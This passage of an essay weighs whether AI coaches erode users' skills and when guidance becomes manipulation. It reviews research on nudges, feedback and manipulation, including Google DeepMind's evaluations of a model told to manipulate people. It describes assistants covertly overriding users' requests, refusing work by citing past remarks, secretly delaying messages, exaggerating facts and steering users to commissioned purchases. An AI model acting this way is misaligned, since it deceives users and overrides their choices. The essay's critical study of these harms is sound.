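The story of the Whispering Earring might have a happier meaning if a device could capture everything that made Nadia who she was. According to an essay that disputes the story's usual moral, the wearers do not disappear, because they gradually move into the earring.

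The earring's wearers have lost the brain tissue that we associate with memory, planning and personality, yet they still run their affairs. The essay infers that the earring must now be storing and running whatever the brain used to. It draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, in which a person's memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way. On this view, a wearer whose character carries on in the earring has lost little that matters.

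The essay also argues that effort may not be valuable in itself. Stimulants make it easier for people with ADHD to do what they already wanted to do, and we don't usually think that these people have betrayed their real selves. The earring may differ only in how much easier it makes this.

The best reply is that the earring does not make the decisions its wearers would have made. The essay compares it with the device in Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me", a jewel that learns to reproduce everything a person's brain does, including its mistakes, and eventually replaces it. The earring's advice, however, is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, so it could come from a separate and more capable mind that knows the wearer very well. A mother may know exactly what will please her toddler and plan his whole day around it, but nobody would conclude that his mind had moved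 into hers.

A defender could compare the earring to stimulants, which also improve people's decisions without turning them into someone else, but people who take stimulants still do the deciding. Nadia might weigh her reasons more patiently on a stimulant, whereas the earring's long-term wearer twitches in response to its clicks. The story never describes what happens inside the earring, so a copy of the wearer could be in there weighing reasons. The wearers' success is not good evidence of a copy, because an excellent adviser would produce the same success. The essay accepts that current AI is nothing like the earring. Nadia could not survive in the profile her coach has of her sleep, quarrels and resolutions.

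### Ordinary influence and an old complaint

A more modest defence treats the coach as one more influence on Nadia, without claiming that it is part of her. Friends, custom and a bad night's sleep already influence her, as does a messaging app that lets her send an insult with one tap, and the coach may be a better influence.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019) that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental processes that respond to reasons of that kind. When an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan by default, for example, a worker may sensibly take the default as a recommendation. Levy therefore rejects the common objection that nudges bypass people's reasoning while other influences give them reasons. If he is right, refusing to nudge people can itself threaten their autonomy by withholding good reasons from them.

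On this account, Nadia's coach gives her a reason by speaking. It stays silent before most messages, so an interruption is evidence that something may be wrong with this one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the coach is right. With the invented false-alarm rates used earlier, only about one interruption in eight is right, which may justify a second look at the message but not automatic agreement. If the coach speaks up because frequent contact keeps customers subscribed, the interruption isn't evidence about the message at all, although she may react the same way. Levy's argument shows that nudges can give reasons, but Nadia can't tell from the nudge alone whether this one does.

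Defenders can also accept that some skills will fade but deny that this is always bad. Few people today regret being unable to recite an epic poem from memory. The earliest well-known complaint that a technology erodes a skill is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BCE. As *How to Use AI to Make Us Smarter* retells it, the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as "an elixir of memory and wisdom". Thamus answers that people will stop practising recall and will seem wise because they have read widely, but understand little.

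The comparison with AI coaching holds in one important way. Thamus was probably right that people who can look things up memorise less, but he left out what they would do instead. Readers can compare two accounts side by side or build on the work of someone who died centuries ago. If Nadia spends the time and attention she saves on something she values more, a critic who counts only the messages she no longer writes could be making the same mistake.

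The comparison between AI coaching and writing fails in other ways. Socrates also complains that a reader can't question a written text and always gets the same words back. An AI coach has neither fault, so it may be a better teacher than a scroll in this respect. But a scroll could not learn which sentence moved a reader and use it on her the next day, which gave her some protection. Societies also had many generations to build schools around writing, while Muse reached millions of people within weeks.

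Readers could also lose their memory for verse and still judge whether writing was good for them. But Nadia needs judgement to tell whether her coach is good for her, and if judgement is one of the skills that fade, she may not notice when she starts losing more than she gains.

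## The case that it depends on how the coach guides

The arguments so far are mostly about how much coaching Nadia gets. According to the third position, the same hours of coaching could leave her better or worse at handling her brother, depending on whether the coach gives her answers or helps her find her own, and whether it gives less help as she improves.

In the toy model of practice, Nadia's skill settles at 22 out of 100 if the coach writes nine of every ten heated messages. If the coach steps in just as often, but half the time only asks a question and leaves the writing to her, she writes 55 per cent of the messages and her skill settles at about 75.

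This assumes that writing a message after a prompt is as good practice for her as writing one without help. The third position depends on something like this being true, and the evidence is mixed.

### Nudges and boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) draw a similar distinction in public policy between nudges and what they call boosts. A nudge is meant to change a person's behaviour without changing her abilities, while a boost is meant to build her competence, which she can then use as she chooses. Automatic enrolment in a pension is a nudge, while teaching people a simple rule for dividing up their money would be a boost.

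A boost can be as simple as a rule of thumb. In one study that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe, small-business owners learned rules such as keeping business money and household money in separate drawers. Their finances improved more than those of owners who took a standard accounting course. In a week, the coach could teach Nadia a comparable rule, such as saving a draft she writes when angry and rereading it after dinner.

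Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also propose distinguishing nudges from boosts by removing the intervention. If people return to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. A computer tutorial that taught people to turn probabilities into counts clearly passes as a boost, because they were still just as good at it 15 weeks later.

We could run the test on Nadia by switching her coach off for a month. Suppose again that she used to stand by 60 of every 100 messages she wrote in anger, and stands by 80 with the coach. If she falls back to 60 without it, the coach was nudging her, and if she stays near 80, it was boosting her. But she might also drop to 45, as the critics fear. The test has no category for that result because it is based on the assumption that a nudge leaves people's abilities unchanged.

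Nadia might instead learn by example from a year of calm wordings. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that a daily nudge can create a habit that lasts without it, in which case the nudge has become a boost.

But lasting effects are not always good. The coach that persuaded Nadia that all conflict is childish would leave her sending soft messages long after she stopped wearing the earpiece. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff would not call this a boost, because a boost has to be open about its aim and needs the person's cooperation. So the improvement must outlast the coach, and Nadia must have known what it was teaching her and agreed to learn it.

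Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff defend boosts partly because no policymaker controls every setting in which people make decisions. The same is true of a coach, so lasting skills are useful even to someone with a continuous coach. For example, Nadia's brother may come to the door while the earpiece is charging. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff do not claim that boosts work better than nudges while both are in place, and they consider it an open question whether a savings boost would raise savings as much as a good default.

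### Moral advice, with and without answers

Philosophers have described both kinds of coach for moral questions. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", which would apply the user's values more consistently than she can. Suppose Nadia has told it that loyalty to her mother comes first, then honesty, then keeping the peace. It would look up the facts, such as how often her brother has cancelled and what shifts he works, and might recommend telling him plainly that their mother was hurt. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such advice would respect Nadia's autonomy and even enhance it, because it would be based on her values and unaffected by her bad temper.

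Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that the user of such a system has little left to do once she has entered her values, so her moral reasoning does not improve. They proposed a Socratic assistant instead. It would ask Nadia what she knows about why her brother cancelled, or whether she would judge a friend as harshly. It would also point out where her answers conflict, and it could supply facts and explain concepts, but she would reach her own conclusion.

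The effect of coaching on agency depends largely on whether people can state their values in advance. Nadia can rank loyalty above honesty ahead of time, but she may only learn what honesty towards her brother requires when she has to decide what to tell him. An adviser that takes her earlier ranking as given skips the part she most needs to think about. Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that when a recommendation surprises Nadia, she can reconsider either the principle or her judgement of the case until the two fit, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This works only if she stops to examine surprising recommendations, which she is less likely to do after months of good ones.

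The Socratic assistant can still lead Nadia to an opinion without ever stating one. For example, "How would your mother feel if she read this?" and "How many times has he let her down?" push her in opposite directions. She might also come to rely on the assistant to raise such questions and never learn to raise them herself, so even a Socratic coach may need to step back eventually.

### Does constant feedback harm learning?

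Teachers use the term "fading" for reducing guidance as a learner improves. Its best-known scientific support comes from research on how people learn movements. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed that research and proposed the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice by steering learners towards the target, but that learners come to rely on the feedback and do worse later when it is gone.

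*Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988), a report for the US Army, describes an experiment in which 72 students practised pushing a slide along a track. They had to reverse direction twice and finish in exactly one second. Each student made 140 attempts. One group saw their time after every attempt, while the other groups saw a graph of their recent times only after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts.

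During practice, the students who got feedback every time did much better. Their average times were off target by 22.3 milliseconds, against 52.1 for those who waited for 15 attempts. In a test without feedback ten minutes later, the groups hardly differed. Two days later, again without feedback, the order had reversed. The students who had received feedback every time were off by 50.6 milliseconds, and those who had waited were off by 25.6. One sentence in the Army report swaps these last two figures, but the report's discussion and the journal article by Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) both say that longer waits led to smaller errors.

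Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that the students who had to wait learned to feel for themselves when they were too fast or too slow. Students with constant feedback didn't need to, so they drifted off target without noticing. If the same is true for Nadia, a coach that comments on every message would stop her from developing her own sense of when she has gone too far.

Even then, the result was fragile. The groups differed in how far their average times were off, but not significantly in how consistent they were. In a companion experiment with 48 students, those who got feedback on every third attempt did not do significantly better two days later than those who got it every time.

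Later reviews gave the hypothesis less support. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) found that the reversal appeared only under particular conditions, including certain laboratory tasks and extensive practice. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback during practice or in later tests, and no significant reversal between the two. They also found the studies severely underpowered, meaning most had too few participants to detect a realistic effect reliably.

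Experiments have had mixed results on how often learners should get feedback. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, people on a ski simulator did better with frequent feedback, perhaps because slalom turns are harder to learn than pushing a slide. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* compared feedback on 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of attempts at a balance task, and only the 67 per cent group improved.

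So the studies do not support a general rule that constant feedback harms learning, although they are too weak to disprove it. Marschall and colleagues concluded that learners do not need feedback after every attempt, because leaving some out did them no harm. Nadia's coach could probably comment on fewer messages without slowing her progress, but there is little reason to expect that commenting less would itself help her learn.

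This research also tests something milder than what happened on the bus, because the feedback comes after the learner has tried, whereas Nadia's coach gave her the wording before she had finished. The nearest equivalent in movement research is physical guidance, in which something holds or steers the learner's body to the right position. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) compared physical guidance with feedback in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, and learners who got frequent physical guidance remembered the movement worst. This was a single experiment, but it suggests that reliance is more of a concern when a coach supplies answers than when it comments on attempts. Similarly, in the tutoring experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a chatbot that gave hints did less harm to later exam results than one that gave answers.

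### Making people think first

A coach can also wait until the user has thought about the problem herself. Designers call features that make people think first "cognitive forcing functions". The standard experiment on them, by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. The 199 participants had to make a meal healthier by swapping one ingredient, and an AI recommended a swap. Some saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the recommendation, or click to ask for it.

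The forcing functions made people less likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a coach built this way might do the least for users who are most inclined to rely on it instead of thinking for themselves.

The experiment measured how well people used the AI, not how well they would do without it. A person could learn to catch an AI's mistakes about carbohydrates without learning much about food. In 2025, Buçinca and other colleagues came closer to measuring people's own skill, in an experiment with 628 people. Some participants got explanations that justified the AI's choice, while others got explanations that contrasted it with the choice a person would probably have made. The second group became better at deciding on their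 own, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

This is some of the better evidence for the third position, because both groups had AI advice and only the explanation differed. Nadia's coach could do something similar by telling her, "You probably read the cancellation as a sign that he doesn't care, but he had just come off a night shift." She would then learn which mistake she tends to make, and might catch it herself next time. However, neither experiment followed people for months, and choosing an ingredient is very different from dealing with a family quarrel.

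### What role the coach should have

Nadia does not want to learn from every exchange. If the coach offers to get her $300 back on a television, she wants the money, and she would be annoyed if it used questions to teach her about refunds instead. Whether the coach should teach her or do the job for her depends partly on its purpose.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) argues that what is appropriate for an AI depends on the role it occupies, just as the norms between people depend on their relationship. A boss, for example, may give an employee orders, but not the other way round. Similarly, a tutor shouldn't hand over all the answers, but an assistant who meets every request with a question is doing the job badly.

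A general-purpose coach has no single role. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, expect people to treat the same AI as an assistant at one moment and as a confidant or coach at another, which makes it hard to say which norms apply. They therefore draw on four values from human relationships to set minimum standards for any such relationship. It should benefit the user, leave her room to grow, respect her autonomy, and involve care for her needs.

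The first two can conflict, since Nadia may benefit from every calm message and still not grow. Manzini and colleagues worry especially about "frictionless" relationships with an AI that always agrees. A user who never meets resistance has few chances to find out that she is wrong, and may start to expect the same ease from other people. A coach that objects to Nadia's drafts avoids this problem, but if it smooths over every quarrel with her brother, it removes friction that she may need in order to learn how to live with him. Manzini and colleagues want people who would like to grow to be able to, but they do not think everyone must use an assistant for self-improvement.

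A more practical proposal, from Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is to let the user choose among a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with her, and a coach that challenges her. When the AI pushes back, it should briefly explain why in terms of her goals, and she can always overrule it. Nadia could choose a concierge for refunds and a coach for dealing with her brother.

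Choosing roles addresses much of the complaint about lost skills, because losing a skill is a much smaller loss when someone has knowingly decided to do without it. It works less well for skills people do not know they need. Nadia, for example, may never think to ask for help judging the coach's advice, although she uses that skill in every role.

Anderson and colleagues also want AI companies to offer at least one mode that they optimise for users' long-term well-being. Companies would judge it by what happens days or weeks later, such as whether people regret what they did or have made progress towards their goals. That would be much better than asking whether they liked the last reply, but it could still miss a loss of skill, because someone like Nadia who relies on the coach for every message may have no regrets. Anderson and colleagues do propose testing whether repeated use deepens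 reliance, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test would be the most direct way to do that.

### People may choose the easier coach

The main objection to the third position is that a coach that builds skill helps only the people who use it, and most people may prefer one that gives them the answer. Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that protected them best. Learners may also misjudge which kind of help is working. Anyone who watched only the practice session in Schmidt and Shapiro's experiment would have picked constant feedback. Nadia, on a bus at six in the evening, wants the wording and does not want to be asked what she hopes to achieve. Companies that earn more from frequent use have little reason to discourage that preference.

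Anderson and colleagues would leave ordinary assistants as they are and make the well-being mode optional. This avoids forcing anyone to accept a demanding coach, but the mode will mostly attract people who already want one.

A better reply is that Nadia can make this choice in January, when she is calm and the effort is still some way off, instead of on the bus. A well-known model for this is Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme that Thaler designed with the economist Shlomo Benartzi. Employees agree now to save a larger share of their pay after each future rise. Saving later feels less painful than saving now, and once people have joined, inertia keeps most of them in.

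Nadia's coach could offer a similar plan. It might suggest a full wording in the first month, only say what was wrong with her draft in the second, and ask a question in the third. After that, it would stay quiet unless the message looked likely to do serious damage. If the manufacturer made this plan the default, even people who never opened the settings would get it. Save More Tomorrow is a nudge by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's definitions, so the plan would use a nudge to deliver a boost.

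The comparison with pensions is weaker in one respect, because a saver who does nothing stays in the scheme, and the money leaves her pay before she sees it. Nadia has to make an effort with every difficult message, and she can avoid it by telling the coach to write the message for her. She will leave the settings alone out of inertia, but she will ask for exceptions when she is tired. If the coach refuses them, it starts to resemble the coach that held back her messages for a day. As a compromise, the coach could give her the wording whenever she asks, keep the plan in place for the next message, and show her at the end of the month how often she asked.

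She may also change her mind about the plan, and a coach that remembers what she said in January could hold her to it. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied AI assistants that give their picture of a user's past more weight than her current request. In one user report Yang collected, an assistant refused an unrelated technical request, citing the user's earlier remark about poor sleep, and kept bringing up the sleep after the user told it to carry on.

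Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people in which the assistant went against an instruction to cancel an arrangement. When it openly resisted, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they did send carried out the instruction. When it quietly wrote a letter that only suspended the arrangement, people sent letters about as often as usual. Three-quarters sent the suspension letter, including 11 who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel.

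Yang does not object to an assistant that follows a rule the user has authorised, so a plan Nadia chose herself is legitimate while she still wants it. But the experiment suggests the coach should withdraw its help openly. If it is only going to ask a question today, it should tell her so, because she might not notice if it gave her deliberately weaker wording.

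## When guidance becomes manipulation

All three positions condemn manipulation. Critics of continuous coaching fear it, Forethought calls coaches that practise it "fallen angels", and people who want coaches to build skill insist that the teaching be open. They can still disagree about whether a particular coach is manipulative, because they don't agree on what manipulation is. The word generally refers to influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person. Giving Nadia good reasons is not manipulation, and most philosophers also distinguish manipulation from force and threats, so the dispute is about influence that falls between good reasons and coercion.

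*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) opens with ten ways a man might change a friend's plans after honest argument has failed. He might, for example, exaggerate the advantages of his own idea, make her feel guilty, nag her, or undermine her trust in her own judgement. People commonly call all ten manipulative, but it is hard to find a feature they share.

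Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, since an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems to do the right thing. A common view is that manipulation is usually wrong to some extent, but that a good enough purpose can outweigh the wrong. Shlomo Cohen denies that it is even typically bad, because he counts as manipulation many of the small tricks people use to put each other at ease.

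### Five accounts of manipulation

Few real manipulative tactics bypass reason, although many people first think of manipulation that way. The usual example is a subliminal advert that makes people want a Coke without their noticing any message. Such adverts would clearly be manipulative if they worked, but they almost certainly work far less well than people imagine. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, by contrast, has thought about what to do, and her guilt was one of the things she thought about. Defining manipulation instead as any influence that isn't a rational argument would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes on a first date.

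A better account is that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that a manipulator exploits someone's ability to act on reasons in order to stop her from responding to them properly. This covers guilt trips, but it leaves open which reasons count. Nadia has good reason to send the calm message if peace with her brother matters most, but sending it may be a mistake if he needs to hear how much he hurt their mother.

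According to a second account, manipulation is a kind of trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the classic case, because he gives Othello false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. The standard counterexample is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, which seems manipulative even though the parent has no false beliefs and knows exactly what the teenager is doing.

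Defenders of this account also disagree about whether the manipulator's opinion or the facts determine if a mental state is faulty. Suppose the coach mistakes a yawn for a sob and sincerely tells Nadia that her brother is in despair. The coach has made an honest error on the first view, but it may have manipulated her on the second.

Nagging fits much better under a third account, on which manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced he needs it, but takes it to keep the doctor happy. Iago is a counterexample, because he misleads Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who defend this account therefore claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

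Noggle has tried to explain manipulation by trickery and by pressure in the same way, arguing that both work by causing mistakes. In his view, pressure succeeds when a person gives in against her better judgement. But a parent whose teenager pesters her for a phone may sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price, and the teenager still seems to have manipulated her.

The fourth account is the one people most often apply to technology. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. One of their examples is a 2017 Australian newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious"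 or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this information to target adverts. An advert timed to reach a teenager at such a moment would fit the definition, because she would not know why she was seeing it then.

Open guilt trips are a problem for this account because people often know when someone is trying to make them feel guilty. Susser and colleagues suspect that these are failed attempts to hide the influence. That is hard to believe of the nagging teenager, who isn't trying to hide the influence and may well get the phone.

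Open cases like this led the philosopher Michael Klenk to a fifth account. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk points out that manipulation is sometimes overt, so hiddenness can't define it. He thinks manipulators share an indifference to reasons. They choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They don't need anyone to believe something false, but they aren't choosing stories to inform anyone either. Moti Gorin similarly argues that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

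On Klenk's account, influence that looks harmless can count as manipulation. Imagine a charity fundraiser who would say anything for a donation but finds that accurate statistics work best, so she uses only those. Her donors hear only good reasons, yet she still seems to manipulate them on this account. A defender could reply that the donors were lucky, since she would have lied if lies had raised more money.

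### Six versions of the scene on the bus

Nadia's quarrel shows how much depends on the choice of account. She has typed the angry message, and the coach does one of six things:

- It asks what she hopes her brother will do after he reads the message.
- It reminds her that in January she resolved to have fewer fights with him.
- It tells her that she slept badly and offers a calmer message, ready to send.
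- It silently holds the message for an hour after she presses the button. The screen says "sending" and she blames the poor signal. When she gets home, she has calmed down and is glad to delete it.
- It tells her that her brother sounded close to breaking down on the phone, when he had only sounded tired.
- It suggests a gift to clear the air and opens a gift service that pays the coach's maker a commission, which it does not mention.

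| What the coach does | Bypasses or subverts reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | No | No | No | No | Depends |
| Reminds her of her own rule | No | No | Depends | No | Depends |
| Hands her a finished message | No | No | No | No | Depends |
| Silently delays the message | Depends | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |
| Exaggerates his distress | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
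| Steers her to a paid gift service | Depends | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Exaggerating the distress of Nadia's brother is the easiest case to classify as manipulation. She forms a false belief and feels more guilt than the facts justify, and the tactic works only while she doesn't notice it. Whether it also counts as pressure depends on whether guilt is a penalty for saying no.

Asking a question is the most innocent version, and some people already use AI this way. onepercentrule's *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was annoyed with a colleague and had an AI ask him questions about how that person might be feeling. Clark found this "profoundly helpful" before a difficult conversation. Unlike Nadia, though, he had asked for the questions.

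On Klenk's indifference account, we can't tell from its wording alone whether even the question is manipulative. One coach might ask it because it helps people think. Another might ask it because, in a test on a million users, it led to the fewest cancelled subscriptions. Nadia would hear the same words from both, but on this account only the second coach would be manipulating her. The question could help her equally in either case, but the difference would show over time, because the second coach would drop it as soon as it found something that kept more subscribers.

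The reminder is harmless if Nadia hears it once. But if the coach repeats it with every draft, the repetition is nagging, and people who think pressure can be manipulative would start to object.

The accounts disagree most about the silent delay. It bypasses Nadia's reasoning, since she never considers whether to wait. But it doesn't make her reasoning worse, because an hour later she thinks more clearly than she did on the bus. The hidden-influence account is also hard to apply. Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct one. The delay is hidden, but it corrects for Nadia's temper. It is manipulative on the trickery account because the word "sending" misleads her. That verdict would be less certain if the screen were blank, since the coach would be changing her circumstances more than her mind. Some philosophers, such as Claudia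 Mills, would not call that manipulation.

When the coach suggests the gift service, everything it says may be true. Nadia's brother might love the gift, in which case her reasoning has led her to a sensible choice. But the advice misleads her by seeming impartial. The commission is hidden, and the suggestion reaches her while she feels bad about the quarrel. If the coach would have suggested the same thing whatever her brother was like, it also took no account of her reasons.

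The accounts disagree because they depend on different facts. The pressure account depends on how hard it is for Nadia to refuse, and the hidden-influence account depends on what she knows, so to apply either we need to know what is going on in her mind. The indifference account depends on how the coach chose its method, which makes it the hardest for Nadia to apply and the easiest for the coach's maker.

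Cohen doubts that any single definition will work. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with typical features such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency. On this view, the exaggeration is a clear case and the silent delay is a borderline one. This fits most of the verdicts in the table, but it doesn't give designers a clear limit to follow.

Whichever account is right, buying the gift would not by itself show that the coach manipulated Nadia, because she may simply like giving gifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists were too quick to see manipulation when poorer people bought things the economists thought unwise.

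*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that manipulation does not always reduce a person's autonomy, and that empirical tests are needed to show that a manipulative technology does. For example, Nadia might approve of the gift on reflection and have good reasons for sending it, but still object to how the coach persuaded her to send it.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

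Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, which makes their definition hard to apply to AI. Suppose the coach's maker tells it only to keep users subscribed. After months of trial and error, the coach mentions Nadia's mother whenever Nadia is about to ignore its advice, because that has worked before. Nobody at the company chose this tactic or knows about it. If a friend did this on purpose, we would call it manipulation.

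People can manipulate without meaning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and although Joan never consciously intends this, it seems fair to call her manipulative. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how to get them to do it. But Joan and Baron's reckless manipulator both have motives, even if they don't fully recognise them, and it is doubtful that an AI coach has any.

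*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues human-set goals with some independence. The term does not imply that the system has intentions like a person's. If Nadia's coach is such a tool, we can look for the recklessness in its maker, who gave the coach a goal and did not check how it was reaching that goal.

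Klenk's account needs the least adjustment. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes focusing on influence that is not accidental, a weaker condition than intention. The coach mentions Nadia's mother because similar remarks worked before, so the remark is not accidental. A mindless system cannot care about Nadia's reasons, but its maker can test whether its behaviour depends on them. The maker could run the coach on a case where the mother has said she doesn't mind the cancelled visit. If the coach still brings up the mother's hurt feelings, it is using the remark to influence Nadia whether or not it gives her a good reason to act.

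Whether a coach manipulates someone and who is to blame for it are separate questions, although both are usually tied to intention. Nadia mainly needs to know whether the coach's methods respond to her reasons, and a test can help answer that without settling whether machines have minds. To decide whom to blame, we also have to ask what the maker knew and what it should have checked.

### Agreeing to it in advance

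In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tie him tighter, and few readers think they wrong him. Suppose Nadia similarly told her coach in January to hold any angry message to her brother for an hour. The delay on the bus might then be a restriction she chose for herself.

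By giving the order, Nadia chose for herself whether and how to pursue her goal. This answers one serious objection, Renzo's argument that if I manipulate you into reaching your own goal, I still impose something on you because I do not leave you free to make that choice.

Nadia's order to hold messages doesn't authorise the coach to hide the delay. Ulysses gave up the power to free himself, but he could see the ropes and knew why he couldn't move. The coach could likewise tell Nadia that it is holding the message until seven, as she asked, and then refuse to release it, just as Ulysses's crew refused to untie him.

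Nadia could agree to the concealment too, perhaps because she knows she would otherwise grab another phone. The word "sending" would still mislead her on the bus, but in a way she had arranged. We similarly allow magicians and opponents in games to try to mislead us. If she understood the arrangement and could cancel it when calm, most of the objection to the silent delay would disappear.

Consent works less well for the exaggeration. Suppose Nadia had told the coach to say whatever it takes to stop her. She could not have foreseen which lies it would tell, and one might lead her to do something else, such as rush to her brother's flat because she thinks he is breaking down. Once she remembered giving this permission, she would also have reason to doubt everything the coach said about her brother, including a true warning.

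The consent must also be real. In medical ethics, many people hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so a coach that talked Nadia into her January order by exaggerating how badly she behaves could not rely on her consent. A passing remark doesn't count as an order either. In one report that Yang collected, a user asked an AI assistant for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused, listed the user's earlier "final" attempts and described the requests as procrastination, although the user had never asked it to enforce anything.

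If Nadia has not ordered the delay, the closest parallel is a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems justified, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help. A coach can nearly always be honest, since it can announce the delay. To justify a secret delay, it would need some reason to think that an open one would fail, and a family quarrel is rarely urgent enough to justify secrecy.

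### How Google DeepMind measured manipulation

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to make this philosophical distinction measurable. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides AI persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. Both definitions concern the likely effects of an AI's output, so neither requires the AI to intend anything.

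El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may give a client sound evidence about exercise and also shame him about his body. Many people also sign up for persuasion, for example to lose weight or learn a skill.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experimental studies based on these definitions, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies used Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. Each person rated their opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic for at least five rounds with the AI, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The researchers told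 the AI to use particular manipulative tactics in half of these conversations. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. In the investment study, they could stake a bonus of about a dollar on their chosen strategy. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

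To measure how often the AI tried to manipulate people, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their sources, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The list draws on several philosophical accounts of manipulation, including those that see it as trickery, such as false promises, and those that see it as pressure, such as pushing people to conform. A second language model searched for these tactics in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had a goal but no such instructions.

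The researchers also had the AI talk to simulated people. The rate of manipulative tactics was 64.5 per cent when they told the AI to manipulate, 22.3 per cent when they gave it only a goal, and 1.9 per cent when it simply had to help the other person decide. Simulated people are a poor guide to how often this would happen with real ones, but giving the AI a side to argue for made manipulative tactics more than ten times as common, although nobody had asked for them. This matters for coaching because a coach whose maker wants it to sell gifts also has a side to argue for.

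To find out whether the AI succeeded, Akbulut and colleagues compared opinions before and after. These are the percentages of people who switched sides, among those who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards:

| Topic | Read cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Investment | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Supplements | 46 | 41 | 55 |

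On policy and investment, both versions of the AI changed significantly more minds than the cards did. But a conversation differs from a set of cards in many ways, and some people may have switched because the AI answered their questions well. Comparing the two versions of the AI is a better test of manipulation, and they did not differ significantly on these two topics. On supplements, the AI instructed to manipulate changed more minds than either the cards or the other version. It also strengthened investors' existing opinions more than the other version did.

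The effects on behaviour were smaller. In the investment study, 52 per cent of those who read cards staked some of their bonus, compared with 60 and 62 per cent of those who talked to the two versions of the AI. There was no significant effect on spending in the policy or supplement studies.

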